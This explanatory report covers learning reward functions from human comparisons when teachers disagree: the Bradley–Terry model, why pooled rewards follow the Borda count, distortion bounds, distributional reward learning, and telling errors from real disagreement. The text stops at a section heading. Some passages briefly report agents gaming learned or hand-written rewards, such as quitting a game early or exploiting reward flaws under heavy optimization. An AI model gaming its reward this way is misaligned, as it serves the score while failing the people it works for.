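# Learning a reward function from human teachers who disagree: combining their answers and choosing whom to ask

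## How a reward is learned from comparisons, and why teachers disagree

Reward learning from human preferences gives an AI system an objective without requiring developers to write a formula for good behaviour. Developers ask people which of two behaviours they prefer, and a program uses many such answers to learn a rule that can score any behaviour. Training then pushes the system towards high-scoring behaviour. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn large language models into assistants. Researchers have also applied it to robots, games and image generation.

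The people who answer do not always agree, and a single score cannot suit two people who want opposite things. Before the system is finished, a person or a formula determines whose views count and by how much. Researchers call the people who answer annotators, labelers, raters or teachers; this report uses "teacher". A comparison is one question put to a teacher, the reward function is the scoring rule learned from the answers, and an option's utility is how good it is for a particular teacher.

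### The loop

Developers turned to learned rewards because hand-written ones are hard to get right. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask what formula would suit a household robot or a car in city traffic, and they list agents that scored well without doing the job, for instance by leaving a game early to avoid losing points. Developers could instead ask people to write ideal answers, but this is slow and expensive. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. In their running example, two language models were asked who the president of South Africa is. One answered "Jacob Zuma", and the other named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change. The teacher chose the second answer, and that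 choice is one data point.

Two groups independently introduced the idea of learning a reward function from comparisons in 2011, but later authors usually cite *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano and colleagues, 2017). In that paper, a human overseer sees two short stretches of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one, and the agent has to learn from as few questions as possible. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the cycle in four steps. First, the agent acts, initially at random. Second, a teacher compares pairs of its actions. Third, a program fits a reward function to the answers. Fourth, the agent trains on that reward, and its new behaviour supplies the next pairs.

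Language-model developers follow the same cycle with text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors for OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Contractors ranked four to nine responses to a prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons. The reward function was a language model that output a single number instead of the next word. Reinforcement learning then raised the score of the system's responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, repeated the cycle roughly once a week, giving each updated model to the crowdworkers who supplied the next comparisons.

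The penalty is there because the reward is only an estimate. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained summarising models increasingly hard against one fixed reward. People liked the summaries better at first, then less, and eventually the reward was negatively correlated with their preferences. The system may therefore learn to pursue any flaw in the reward, including one that comes from mishandled disagreement. Direct Preference Optimization is a simpler method that adjusts the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward function. It doesn't avoid the problem because, as Liu and colleagues note, it makes the same assumption about how people choose.

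### The Bradley–Terry model

That assumption is the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo and to its formal statement by Bradley and Terry in 1952; sports statisticians have long ranked players with it. In the form that matters here, the probability that a teacher picks option A over option B is

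P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U(A) − U(B))))

where U(A) and U(B) are the teacher's utilities for the two options and β, the rationality parameter, describes how reliably the teacher picks the option that is better by the teacher's own lights. Take a utility gap of 1 in favour of A. With β = 0.5 the teacher picks A 62% of the time, with β = 1 it is 73%, and with β = 3 it is 95%. At β = 0 the choice is a coin-flip whatever the gap. The size of the gap matters as well: at β = 1, a gap of 0.1 gives barely 52%, so the model expects most mistakes on close calls, which is a large part of its appeal.

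Fitting a reward means finding the scores that make the recorded answers as probable as possible under this formula. The answers can't determine the zero point, however many are collected. Adding 100 to every score changes no probability, because the formula uses only the difference between scores. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to set the zero by convention, and they shifted the scores so that the responses their contractors had written averaged 0.

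Comparisons also leave the unit of utility undetermined. Doubling β and halving every utility gap gives the same probabilities, so a 95% preference fits β = 3 with a gap of 1 just as well as β = 1 with a gap of 3. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023) prove the corresponding result for estimating β in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*. They show that how often a teacher picks one item over another determines that teacher's β only up to an unknown scaling factor, unless the utility gap is already known. This matters little when teachers share the same utilities, because the factor is the same for all of them. If one picks A over B 62% of the time and another does so 95% of the time, the second has six times the β of the first. The same calculation fails when teachers have different utilities, because a rate of 62% could come from an erratic teacher who cares a good deal about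 the difference or from a careful one who values A and B almost equally.

The early language-model projects avoided the question by leaving β out of the choice formula, which amounts to setting it to 1 for everybody. (The β that does appear in their papers is the weight of the penalty on drift, an unrelated quantity.)

The Bradley–Terry model also places all options on one line, so it cannot represent circular preferences like those in rock-paper-scissors. Fang and colleagues describe this limit in terms of free parameters. Ten options form 45 pairs, each of which could have its own probability, but the model has only nine free parameters to describe them all.

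### One imaginary teacher

Fitting a single reward and a single β to all the teachers' answers produces a pooled reward and treats the teachers as if they were one person. Freedman and colleagues call this the single-teacher assumption and find it in almost all deployed systems.

Suppose ten teachers answer the same comparison and seven choose A over B. With β = 1, the best-fitting reward puts A above B by the logarithm of 7/3, about 0.85. The result is the same whether all ten prefer A and three answered by mistake, or three actually prefer B. In the second case, three people in ten get the option they consider worse, and their answers only make the gap between the two rewards somewhat smaller. With many options, pooling the answers can implicitly amount to a vote by Borda count, a rule that ranks an option by how often it beats the others. Some teams take a majority vote before fitting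 the reward, so a seven-to-three split is recorded the same way as a unanimous choice.

The projects that built on this assumption measured how far it was from the truth. The figures are history by now, from 2020 and 2022:

| Project | Who was compared with whom | Agreement | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | labelers with researchers | 77% | 23% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | researchers with each other | 73% | 27% |
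| Ouyang and colleagues | labelers who supplied training data, with each other | 72.6% | 27.4% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | a separate group of labelers, with each other | 77.3% | 22.7% |
| Bai and colleagues | researchers with crowdworkers | about 63% | about 37% |

Agreement of 63% is not much, because two people answering at random would agree half the time. Stiennon and colleagues got higher agreement partly by training their labelers to agree with the researchers and monitoring them throughout. The labelers ended up matching the researchers at least as often as the researchers matched one another.

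Rates like these cannot show why teachers disagree. Two teachers who want the same thing, and who each pick the better option 84% of the time, will agree on about 73% of comparisons. The same calculation gives 73% for two teachers drawn at random from a population in which nobody makes mistakes but 16% hold the opposite view on each question.

Contested comparisons also make up a sizeable share of more recent data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual answers behind two preference datasets in *Diverging Preferences* (published at ICML 2025). In MultiPref, where four people judged each of about 10,000 pairs, opinions diverged on 39% of the pairs. In HelpSteer2, where three to five people judged each of about 12,000 pairs, the figure was 24%. Zhang and colleagues left out pairs on which everybody saw a tie or only a slight difference. These percentages are not directly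 comparable with the older ones, because they count pairs on which anyone in a small panel dissented. If any two people disagree 27% of the time through independent errors, about half of all four-person panels will contain a dissenter.

### Why they disagree

Some answers are slips, in which a tired, hurried or inattentive teacher picks an option that a second look would have ruled out. Bai and colleagues told their crowdworkers to reward only responses that were both helpful and honest, yet the workers often preferred responses with broken web links, which they could have detected with one click. Slips are probably common. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of disagreement in language data, cites a 2025 result by Abercrombie and colleagues that annotators gave inconsistent responses around 25% of the time across four tasks. A conflict between values cannot explain why a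 person contradicts himself, but these tasks were not reward-learning comparisons, so the rate may not carry over.

Teachers also make errors because they lack expertise, and taking more care would not prevent these. One HelpSteer2 prompt asks for an algorithm to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n, and one response offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers. A teacher who knows some number theory will notice the mistake, but one who doesn't may be taken in by the fluent, confident answer. The usual remedy is to give the less expert teacher a lower β. But if β can't be negative, the model can't represent a teacher who does worse than chance, as someone who consistently chooses confident wrong answers would. A single β per teacher also can't represent someone who judges number theory badly but recipes very well.

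Teachers can also disagree because they interpret the question differently. Another HelpSteer2 prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server". One response was a paragraph in which the server described itself, and the other printed a command prompt, as a real server might. Each is right on one reading of the request. The instructions given to teachers can be ambiguous too. Bai and colleagues largely let their workers decide what "helpful" meant. *Safe RLHF* (2023) gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Its crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference, but 69.00% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety when they judged the two separately. Separating the questions removed part of the disagreement, though about a third of the judgements still conflicted.

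Finally, teachers may understand the question, know the facts, answer carefully and still want different things. A MultiPref prompt asks for acceptable ways to discipline a pet physically. One response rejects the idea and the other lists methods, and which one a teacher prefers depends on what they think of hitting animals. Teachers also differ in taste. Another prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and people disagreed about whether 356 words or 53 was the right length for a reply. In the Bradley–Terry model, such teachers have different utilities, and changing β will not reconcile them.

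It is hard to say how much each source contributes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference and not annotator error, with more than 75% of cases involving things like length, complexity or an unclear prompt. They read contested pairs and judged what had probably divided the annotators, but the three authors who did the coding agreed with each other only moderately. Their "errors" category also covers only mistakes in the responses, such as invented facts, and a teacher who clicked the wrong button leaves no trace in the text. The analysis is good evidence that reasonable people had grounds to differ on most of these pairs, but it does not set an upper limit on how often teachers made such slips.

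Some disagreements can't be classified clearly. Xu and Jurgens cite work in which members of a community labelled gang-related language differently from academic annotators. The community members may understand the words better, which would be a difference in expertise, or they may judge the speakers differently, which would be a difference in values. The cause of a disagreement matters because independent mistakes average out as more answers are collected, but a seven-to-three split in the population remains. Telling the two apart requires extra assumptions or extra data, such as asking the same person the same question twice.

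### What the designer decides

Anyone who builds a reward this way makes three decisions, often without noticing. One is how to combine the answers. The publicly released version of HelpSteer2 left out the examples with high disagreement. This looks like routine data cleaning, but it is also a decision to keep contested questions from shaping the reward.

Designers also choose which comparisons to ask for and which to keep. InstructGPT's prompts came mainly from people who were already using OpenAI's models, and more than 96% of the text was in English. Bai and colleagues discarded every comparison on which the worker expressed only the weakest preference, so their reward was not trained on pairs that the workers themselves rated as close.

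The third is whom to ask. Roughly 20 prolific crowdworkers supplied about 80% of Bai and colleagues' data at one stage, and the team chose its preferred workers mostly for the sophistication of their writing. Ouyang and colleagues screened for sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and for skill at spotting harmful text. Freedman and colleagues let the learning system choose the teacher for each question by reliability and cost. They state that their teachers all share one utility function and differ only in how well they report it. If teachers' utility functions differ, the method could do harm, because a model that can explain disagreement only by a low β would treat someone who consistently holds a minority view as someone who makes many mistakes.

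## What happens when all answers are pooled into one reward

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that a reward function fitted to all teachers' answers ranks options by Borda count, which is each option's average win rate against the other options across all teachers. The result covers any "hidden context", meaning anything that influences an answer but is not an input to the reward function, such as the teacher's identity or a momentary lapse of attention. The theorem therefore holds whether teachers make mistakes, want different things, or both.

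### Where the Borda count comes from

Write p(A,C) for the share of pooled answers that pick A over C, r(A) for the fitted reward of A, and σ(x) for the S-shaped curve 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The imaginary single teacher has β = 1, so the model predicts that A beats C with probability σ(r(A) − r(C)). Fitting means maximising the log-likelihood, and each pair contributes this term to it:

p(A,C) · log σ(r(A) − r(C)) + p(C,A) · log σ(r(C) − r(A))

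If r(A) rises slightly, this term changes at the rate p(A,C) − σ(r(A) − r(C)), which is the observed win rate minus the predicted one. At the best fit, no small change to r(A) can improve the total, so these differences must cancel out over all of A's opponents:

sum over C of σ(r(A) − r(C)) = sum over C of p(A,C)

The right-hand side is A's Borda count, up to division by the number of opponents. The left-hand side is the model's prediction of the same total. The fit therefore matches every option's total, though it may get every individual pair wrong.

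The predicted totals follow the order of the rewards. Suppose r(A) is greater than r(B). Because σ is strictly increasing, the model gives A a better chance than B of beating any third option, and a more than even chance of beating B directly. A's predicted total is therefore larger, and since predicted and observed totals are equal, A also has the larger Borda count. By the same reasoning, options with equal rewards have equal totals, so the rewards and the Borda counts rank the options identically.

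An example from the paper's proofs, with three options and teachers who make no errors, shows what can go wrong. The utilities of A, B and C are 10, 3 and 2 for 60% of the teachers; 0, 3 and 2 for 30%; and 0, 1 and 2 for 10%. Solving the equations above for this population gives rewards of 1.03 for A and 1.17 for B, with C set at 0.

| Pair | Teachers who prefer the first option | Prediction of the fitted reward |
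|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 46% |
| A or C | 60% | 74% |
| B or C | 90% | 76% |

A has by far the highest average utility (6, against 2.8 for B and 2 for C), and a majority prefers it to each of its rivals, which makes it what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner. The pooled reward still ranks B first, because B wins 65% of its comparisons on average and A wins 60%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the risk of missing a Condorcet winner among the known failures that reward learning inherits from the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that teachers can gain by misreporting. If the 60% who like A best falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 35% and A would come first.

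The theorem requires that developers ask about every pair of options equally often, have unlimited data, and use a reward function that can fit any ranking. If some pairs come up more often than others, an option's most frequent opponents count for more. A reward function can fit any ranking if each option's reward can be set independently. A neural network only approximates this, because changing its score for one response also shifts its scores for similar ones. If some option never loses, the best fit would push its reward to infinity, but the result still holds when developers add the usual small penalty on large rewards.

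*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that Direct Preference Optimization, which skips the separate reward function, also follows the Borda count. The paper gives a case in which adding a third response reverses the order of the first two. Half the teachers rate the first two responses 6 and 1, and the other half rate them 3 and 9. The second response has the higher average and wins slightly more often. When a third response that everybody rates 2 is added, the first overtakes the second, with a Borda count of 0.62 against 0.55, even though their ratings haven't changed. This happens because both groups rate the third response below the first, but one group rates it above the second.

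### Why a mixture of teachers is not one teacher

Collecting more answers would not close the gaps between the last two columns of the table. Shirali and colleagues prove that a mixture of Bradley–Terry teachers is in general not a Bradley–Terry teacher, so no single reward can reproduce the pooled answers.

The proof uses cycles. For one Bradley–Terry teacher, the odds of picking A over B are exp(r(A) − r(B)). The odds of A over B, B over C and C over A multiply to 1 because the rewards cancel. A single teacher is therefore as likely to produce the cycle "A over B, B over C, C over A" as its reverse, but a population of teachers may be more likely to produce one than the other.

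Pooling can hide strong preferences if, for example, three groups of equal size rank the options A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, with utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0 and β = 10. In the pooled answers, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 66% of the time. If one answer is drawn for each pair, this cycle is more than seven times as likely as its reverse. Each option wins half its comparisons, so the best-fitting reward gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either answer on every pair. Someone who saw only that reward might conclude that the teachers were indifferent, even though nearly every answer expressed a firm preference.

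Pooled answers can also fail to fit a single Bradley–Terry model when all the teachers share one goal. Suppose everyone gives A, B and C utilities of 2, 1 and 0, but half the teachers have β = 1 and half have β = 5. In the pooled answers, A beats B 86.2% of the time, and so does B against C. A single Bradley–Terry teacher with those win rates would pick A over C 97.5% of the time, but the pooled rate is 94.0%. The misfit here distorts the sizes of the rewards but not their order, because every teacher is more likely to pick the better option than the worse one. The order can also be wrong when teachers want different things.

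### What errors reveal about strength of preference

Pooled answers show which option teachers choose more often, and they may also reflect how strong the teachers' preferences are. Suppose 60% of teachers rate option A 0.6 and option B 0.5, while the other 40% rate A 0 and B 1. Average utility is 0.36 for A and 0.70 for B, so B is much better by that standard.

With β = 50, teachers hardly ever err. The larger group picks A 99.3% of the time despite the small gap in utility, and the smaller group almost never does. A wins 59.6% of the pooled answers and gets the higher reward, although its average utility is about half of B's. With β = 5, the larger group picks A only 62% of the time, while the smaller group still picks B more than 99% of the time. A's share falls to 37.6%, and B gets the higher reward. The teachers' utilities are the same in both cases. The option with the higher reward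 changes at a β of about 16.

Teachers who barely prefer A will often pick B by mistake, and those mistakes are the only sign in the data that their preference is weak. Nearly error-free teachers give the same answer whether they value A over B by 0.1 or by 1. Developers have good reasons to want careful teachers, but when such teachers disagree, a reward fitted to their answers reflects how many prefer each option and not how strongly.

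Errors are at best a rough measure of how strongly teachers prefer an option. Suppose the group that strongly prefers B makes up 15% of teachers instead of 40%. B still has the higher average utility, 0.575 against 0.51, but at β = 5 A wins 53% of the answers. The minority already picks B almost every time, so its answers can't express a stronger preference. Errors also reflect preference strength only if they depend on the utility gap, as Bradley–Terry assumes. If every teacher instead answered a random tenth of questions wrongly, whatever the gap, A would win 58% in the original 60/40 population. And if the two groups differ in reliability, the more careful one gains influence. With β = 50 for the larger group and β = 5 for the smaller, A is back at 59.9%.

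### How much average utility pooling can lose

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) bound how large this loss can get. The distortion of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of what the method picks, in the population where that ratio is largest. A method with a distortion of 1 always achieves the best average utility, while a method with a distortion of 3 may achieve only a third of it. In the 60/40 population at β = 50, the ratio is 0.70/0.36, or 1.94.

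Their results cover teachers who both make errors and want different things. Each teacher has utilities between 0 and 1 and answers according to their own Bradley–Terry model, with the same β for everybody. The learner draws teachers at random from the population and, in the basic version, draws the two options in each comparison independently from one fixed distribution. The number of teachers grows without limit, so sampling error does not affect the results.

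The proofs measure how far the S-shaped curve departs from a straight line. If win rates rose in proportion to utility gaps, the average win rate would depend only on the average gap, and pooled answers would show which of two options has the higher average utility. On the real curve, a very slight preference moves the win rate by β/4 per unit of utility, while a gap of one full unit moves it by only σ(β) − 1/2. At β = 5 these figures are 1.25 and 0.49. Weak preferences can thus count for 2.53 times as much, per unit of utility, as the strongest ones. In general the ratio is

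(β/2) · (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

For the Borda count, Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion is at most the square of this ratio, about 6.4 at β = 5. The ratio is squared because they use the straight-line approximation twice, once to compare the Borda winner with a typical opponent and once to compare the truly best option with that same opponent.

| β | Chance that a teacher picks an option worth 0 over one worth 1 | The ratio | Its square: upper bound for Borda |
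|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0.7% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The last column gives an upper bound, so the true worst case for Borda may be lower. Gölz and colleagues show only that the true worst case always exceeds the unsquared ratio and is at least about β when β is large. The guarantee weakens as teachers become more reliable, for the reason the 60/40 example illustrates. The ratio approaches 1 as β approaches 0, but the answers also become very noisy. At β = 0.1, B would win only 50.8% of the answers in the 60/40 population, and a developer would need a great many answers to detect B's lead.

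These bounds also apply outside training. Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks language models by fitting one Bradley–Terry model to votes from visitors with very different tasks. Its top-ranked model is therefore a kind of Borda winner, and Gölz and colleagues point out that a lower-ranked model could be considerably more useful to the average visitor.

### Why one comparison per person is not enough

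A better voting rule can't remove the loss altogether. Siththaranjan and colleagues demonstrate this with two options and teachers who make no errors. One option is worth 0 to everybody. If the other is worth 3 to half the teachers and −1 to the rest, its average is 1. If it is worth 1 to half of them and −3 to the rest, its average is −1. The teachers' answers split evenly in both cases, so no method can use them to determine which option has the higher average.

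Gölz and colleagues prove that the errors of Bradley–Terry teachers do not settle such cases when each teacher answers a single comparison. Their construction has many options, one of which is special. A small minority gives the special option a value of 1 and every other option 0. The majority gives the special option 0 and every other option a tiny positive value. If that value is 0.01 and β = 5, a minority of about 2.5% balances the two groups so that the special option wins exactly half its comparisons. The other options also tie with one another, because every teacher values them equally.

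So the learner receives only a long series of coin flips, which would look the same whichever option was special. It can only guess which option that is, and with many options it will almost always guess wrong. The special option has an average utility of about 0.0247 and each of the others about 0.0098, a ratio of 2.53. No rule can therefore guarantee a distortion below the ratio in the third column of the table.

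If each teacher answers several comparisons, the learner has more information, because someone who repeatedly picks the same option probably belongs to the minority. A method can use this only if it tracks who gave which answer. Standard RLHF doesn't, and Gölz and colleagues show that the same limit applies to it even when every teacher answers many questions. Their proof covers most sensible rules, since it applies to any rule that seldom picks an option that loses head-to-head to every other.

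Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit exactly. Instead of fitting a reward function, it treats training as a game between two policies, where a policy is a set of probabilities for producing each response. The aim is to find a policy that no rival beats more than half the time under the pooled win rates. The policy with the best average utility is one of those rivals, so the winning policy must at least tie with it. Applying the straight-line approximation once then gives a distortion of 2.53 at β = 5. Gölz and colleagues give the example of a teacher who would pick the worst possible option over the best 1% of the time, for whom β is about 4.6 and the guarantee is about 2.34. But Nash learning still pools the answers. With only two options, it selects the one favored in the majority of answers, so in the 60/40 population at β = 50 it would select A, which also has the higher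 fitted reward.

The gap between the two methods widens when training has to stay near the starting model, as it does in practice. Nash learning keeps its guarantee, but the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β, and Direct Preference Optimization does no better. In the example behind this result, teachers see one popular response in nearly all their comparisons, but the starting model almost never produces it. The fitted reward mostly reflects the comparisons involving that response and ranks two rarer responses in the wrong order. Training cannot move far enough from the starting model to make the popular response common, so it favors the worse of the two rarer responses, which has the higher reward. If the developers also select pairs in a correlated way, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit. These cases rely on a mismatch between the responses that teachers compare and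 those that the starting model tends to give. Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can get when the two match, which is closer to how some developers collect comparisons.

### Learning a range of rewards for each option

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial remedy, distributional preference learning, in which the program estimates a spread of utilities for each option instead of a single number. In one version each option has a mean m and a standard deviation s, and the probability that A beats B is

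P(A over B) = Φ((m(A) − m(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version divides the scale into ten fixed levels and learns a probability for each. A wide spread marks an option on which the answers conflict.

The first test used artificial data, with options numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everyone valued an option at its number. From 0.8 upwards, half the simulated answers used a utility of twice the option's number and half used zero, so average utility still equaled the number. The ordinary fitted reward closely followed the Borda count and dropped sharply at 0.8. Option 0.9 has the same Borda count as option 0.4, although its average utility is more than twice as high. The distributional version produced wide spreads for exactly the options above 0.8.

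The second experiment used the helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward functions on each kind separately and on both together, without labelling which instruction each answer followed. They then tested the reward functions on 187 pairs of replies to "jailbreak" prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. One reply in each pair was safe and the other gave the harmful help.

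| Reward function | Preferred the harmful reply | Agreed with teachers about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary, both combined | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Ten-level distribution, mean score | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten-level distribution, cautious score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious score is the first percentile of a reply's distribution, so a reply scores low if even part of the data counts against it. Using this score almost halved the rate at which the ordinary combined reward preferred harmful replies, but lowered helpfulness by two percentage points. Without the cautious score, the distributional reward did worse than the ordinary one. The improvement therefore came from choosing to avoid contested replies, which the spreads of the distributions made possible.

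This is weak evidence about people who disagree, because the conflict in the data was between two sets of instructions. Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel half the comparisons under the opposite instruction, since a reward model could otherwise infer the instruction from the prompt. They also scored existing replies instead of training a chatbot on the new reward.

A deeper problem with reading the spreads as disagreement is that the formula treats the utilities of A and B as independent draws, as if a teacher's opinion of A were unrelated to their opinion of B. When there are only two options and the answers split evenly, equal means fit the answers perfectly with any spreads. Shirali and colleagues prove more generally that no estimator in a broad class that includes maximum likelihood can consistently recover, from anonymous answers, how much teachers differ in the gap they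 see between two options. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that pairwise answers also cannot identify hidden types of teacher, and that doing so requires rankings of at least three responses. Careless answers widen the spreads too. A wide spread is therefore a reason to look more closely at an option, but it does not show why the answers conflict.

### The case for pooling

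Pooling preserves the correct ranking when teachers share one utility function and differ only in reliability, provided each of them does better than chance. Siththaranjan and colleagues identify a broader safe case, which includes some real disagreement. A teacher's deviation is the difference between their utility for an option and the population's average for it. The pooled reward ranks options by average utility if deviations are independent from one option to the next and follow the same distribution for every option, and if that distribution meets a mild condition, which normal distributions do. The ranking can go wrong when some options are more divisive than others, as in the artificial experiment, or when a teacher's deviations are correlated across options, as they are for people who dislike everything of a certain kind.

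There is little evidence so far on how often this matters in practice. Shirali and colleagues simulated three types of teacher, who preferred long, short and medium-length text, and had them relabel Anthropic's comparisons. A reward fitted to the pooled answers agreed with the types' average reward on 89.6% of test pairs. Their improved method, which trains only on answers that all three types share, raised this to 93.9%. The gain is modest for a method that needs much richer data, but real teachers disagree about more than length, and an average over test pairs could hide large losses on the few that matter most.

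Defenders of pooling can also question whether it should be judged by average utility, which requires a common scale that comparisons do not supply. If the larger group's true gap in the 60/40 example were 1 instead of 0.1, A would have the higher average, yet at β = 50 the pooled answers would look almost the same. Saying that pooling chose wrongly therefore requires knowing that the smaller group cares more. The Borda count does not require this knowledge. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, for error-free teachers, an option's Borda count equals the average over teachers of the share of options that each considers worse than that option. Each teacher's opinion therefore runs from 0 to 1, and nobody gains influence by feeling strongly. They also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous".

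Broad acceptability may also be a sensible aim for a system that must behave the same way towards everybody. In the three-option example, choosing A gives 60% of teachers their favourite and 40% their last choice, while B, the Borda winner, is nobody's last choice. Shirali and colleagues criticise a similar outcome as promoting mediocrity. In their example, one group of teachers strongly favours long summaries, an equally large group strongly favours short ones, and a third mildly prefers medium length. Pooling picks medium, although long and short summaries both have a higher average utility. Whether medium is a fair compromise depends on what the summaries are for.

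The defence is weakest when a minority has much at stake. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions and learns from its users' feedback. Most users come from well-off families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on the pooled reward makes the chatbot mention the grant less. Well-off users save a few seconds of reading, while poorer students may never learn how they could afford college. No compromise option reduces this harm, and if teachers make few errors, their answers would look the same even if the poorer students cared only slightly.

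## Telling error from real disagreement and learning a reward for each teacher

Suppose 60% of the answers to a comparison favour option A and 40% favour option B. This split could come from identical teachers who each pick A with probability 0.6, or from a population in which 60% firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. Developers can tell which by asking every teacher the same question again. Identical teachers whose two answers are independent will repeat their first answer 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time, while nearly everyone in the divided population will repeat theirs.

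### Asking the same question twice

Many populations will lie somewhere between these extremes. Let p be a teacher's own probability of picking A, m the average of p over all teachers, and V its variance. The share of teachers who repeat themselves is then

m² + (1 − m)² + 2V

With m = 0.6, V is 0 if all teachers are identical and 0.24 if every teacher is certain, so a repeat rate of 76% would put a population halfway between. As a rule of thumb for a whole dataset, the rate at which two different teachers disagree exceeds the rate at which one teacher contradicts himself by 2V, averaged over the questions. OpenAI's labelers for InstructGPT disagreed with each other on about 27% of comparisons. If they also contradicted themselves on 25% of repeated questions, hardly any of that disagreement would come from stable differences between people, but if they did so on only 5%, most of it would.

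Repeating a question once still doesn't show exactly how teachers differ. In one population, half the teachers might always give the same answer, with 60% of them picking A and 40% picking B, while the other half pick A with a probability of 0.6 each time. In another, half might pick A 95% of the time and half 25% of the time. In both populations, 60% of answers are A, and teachers give the same answer twice about 76% of the time. Asking a third time would separate the two populations only slightly, since 41% of teachers would pick A all three times in the first and 44% in the second.

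This assumes that a teacher's second answer doesn't depend on the first. Someone who remembers the first answer may give it again to seem consistent, which makes a slip look like a conviction. A teacher who always clicks the left-hand response, or always the longer one, will also repeat the same answer without having weighed the responses. Swapping the two sides exposes the habit of clicking left but not the habit of choosing the longer response. A teacher who has seen fifty more responses since, or has thought the matter over, may answer differently the second time even though both answers were sincere, which makes a conviction look like a slip.

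Even a clean test measures only how stable an answer is. A teacher who knows too little number theory to spot a wrong algorithm will make the same mistake twice, and a teacher who likes two responses equally will switch between them without making any mistake. Stable disagreement is therefore a sign that teachers differ in something lasting, which may be knowledge or values.

Few datasets contain the repeats that the test requires. Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *PrefMoE*, a paper on learning rewards for simulated robots, that one annotator may judge the same pair differently on two occasions, but they do not measure how often this happens. The public leaderboard Chatbot Arena had collected 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. Aiyer and Shao (2026) observe in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that this is fewer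 than three votes per person on average. Those votes were also spread over different prompts.

### Estimating reliability from one shared pair

If a teacher answers the same pair many times, developers can also estimate that teacher's rationality parameter, β. Let P be the share of answers in which the teacher picks the worse option, and g the utility gap between the two options. Under the Bradley–Terry model P = 1/(1 + exp(βg)), which rearranges to

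βg = ln(1/P − 1)

Freedman and colleagues use the right-hand side as their estimate of β, which is correct up to the common factor g because all their teachers have the same utilities. The estimate is 1.0 for a teacher who picks the worse option 27% of the time and 2.9 for one who picks it 5% of the time.

Freedman and colleagues tested the procedure on two simulated teachers, one almost random (β = 0.01) and one with β = 1. A program acted at random for 1,000 steps, sometimes questioning a teacher. The researchers then rescaled the estimates of β so that the larger one equalled 1. Across 100 simulations, the mean squared error was 0.061. Its square root, about 0.25, is small compared with the difference of 0.99 between the teachers, but an almost random teacher is easy to distinguish from a fairly reliable one.

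Ranking several good teachers takes far more answers. After 100 answers to the shared pair, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.2 for a teacher who errs 27% of the time, 0.5 for one who errs 5% of the time and 1.0 for one who errs 1% of the time. A teacher who never picks the worse option gets an infinite estimate. Harder pairs help, because careful people make too few mistakes to measure unless the choice is close.

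The formula also requires someone to know which option is worse. This is easy in one of Freedman and colleagues' examples, because the "teachers" are COVID-19 tests and the better option is a patient without the virus. The researchers use published figures on how often the tests detect an infection to estimate β as 0.36 for a symptom survey (a 41% error rate), 1.32 for an antigen test (21%) and 2.54 for a laboratory PCR test (7%).

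With human teachers, the obvious substitute for a known answer is the majority's choice. Suppose most people prefer A, but one teacher firmly prefers B and picks it 95% of the time. If B is counted as the worse option, the formula gives −2.9, which is the score of a very reliable teacher with the sign reversed. Since β can't be negative, her estimate becomes zero, as if she chose at random. Freedman and colleagues warn that estimates of β could be biased by education, seniority or cultural background, and that a system that uses them to choose teachers might then seldom ask certain groups. They suggest auditing the estimates for such patterns.

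### Methods that assume one right answer

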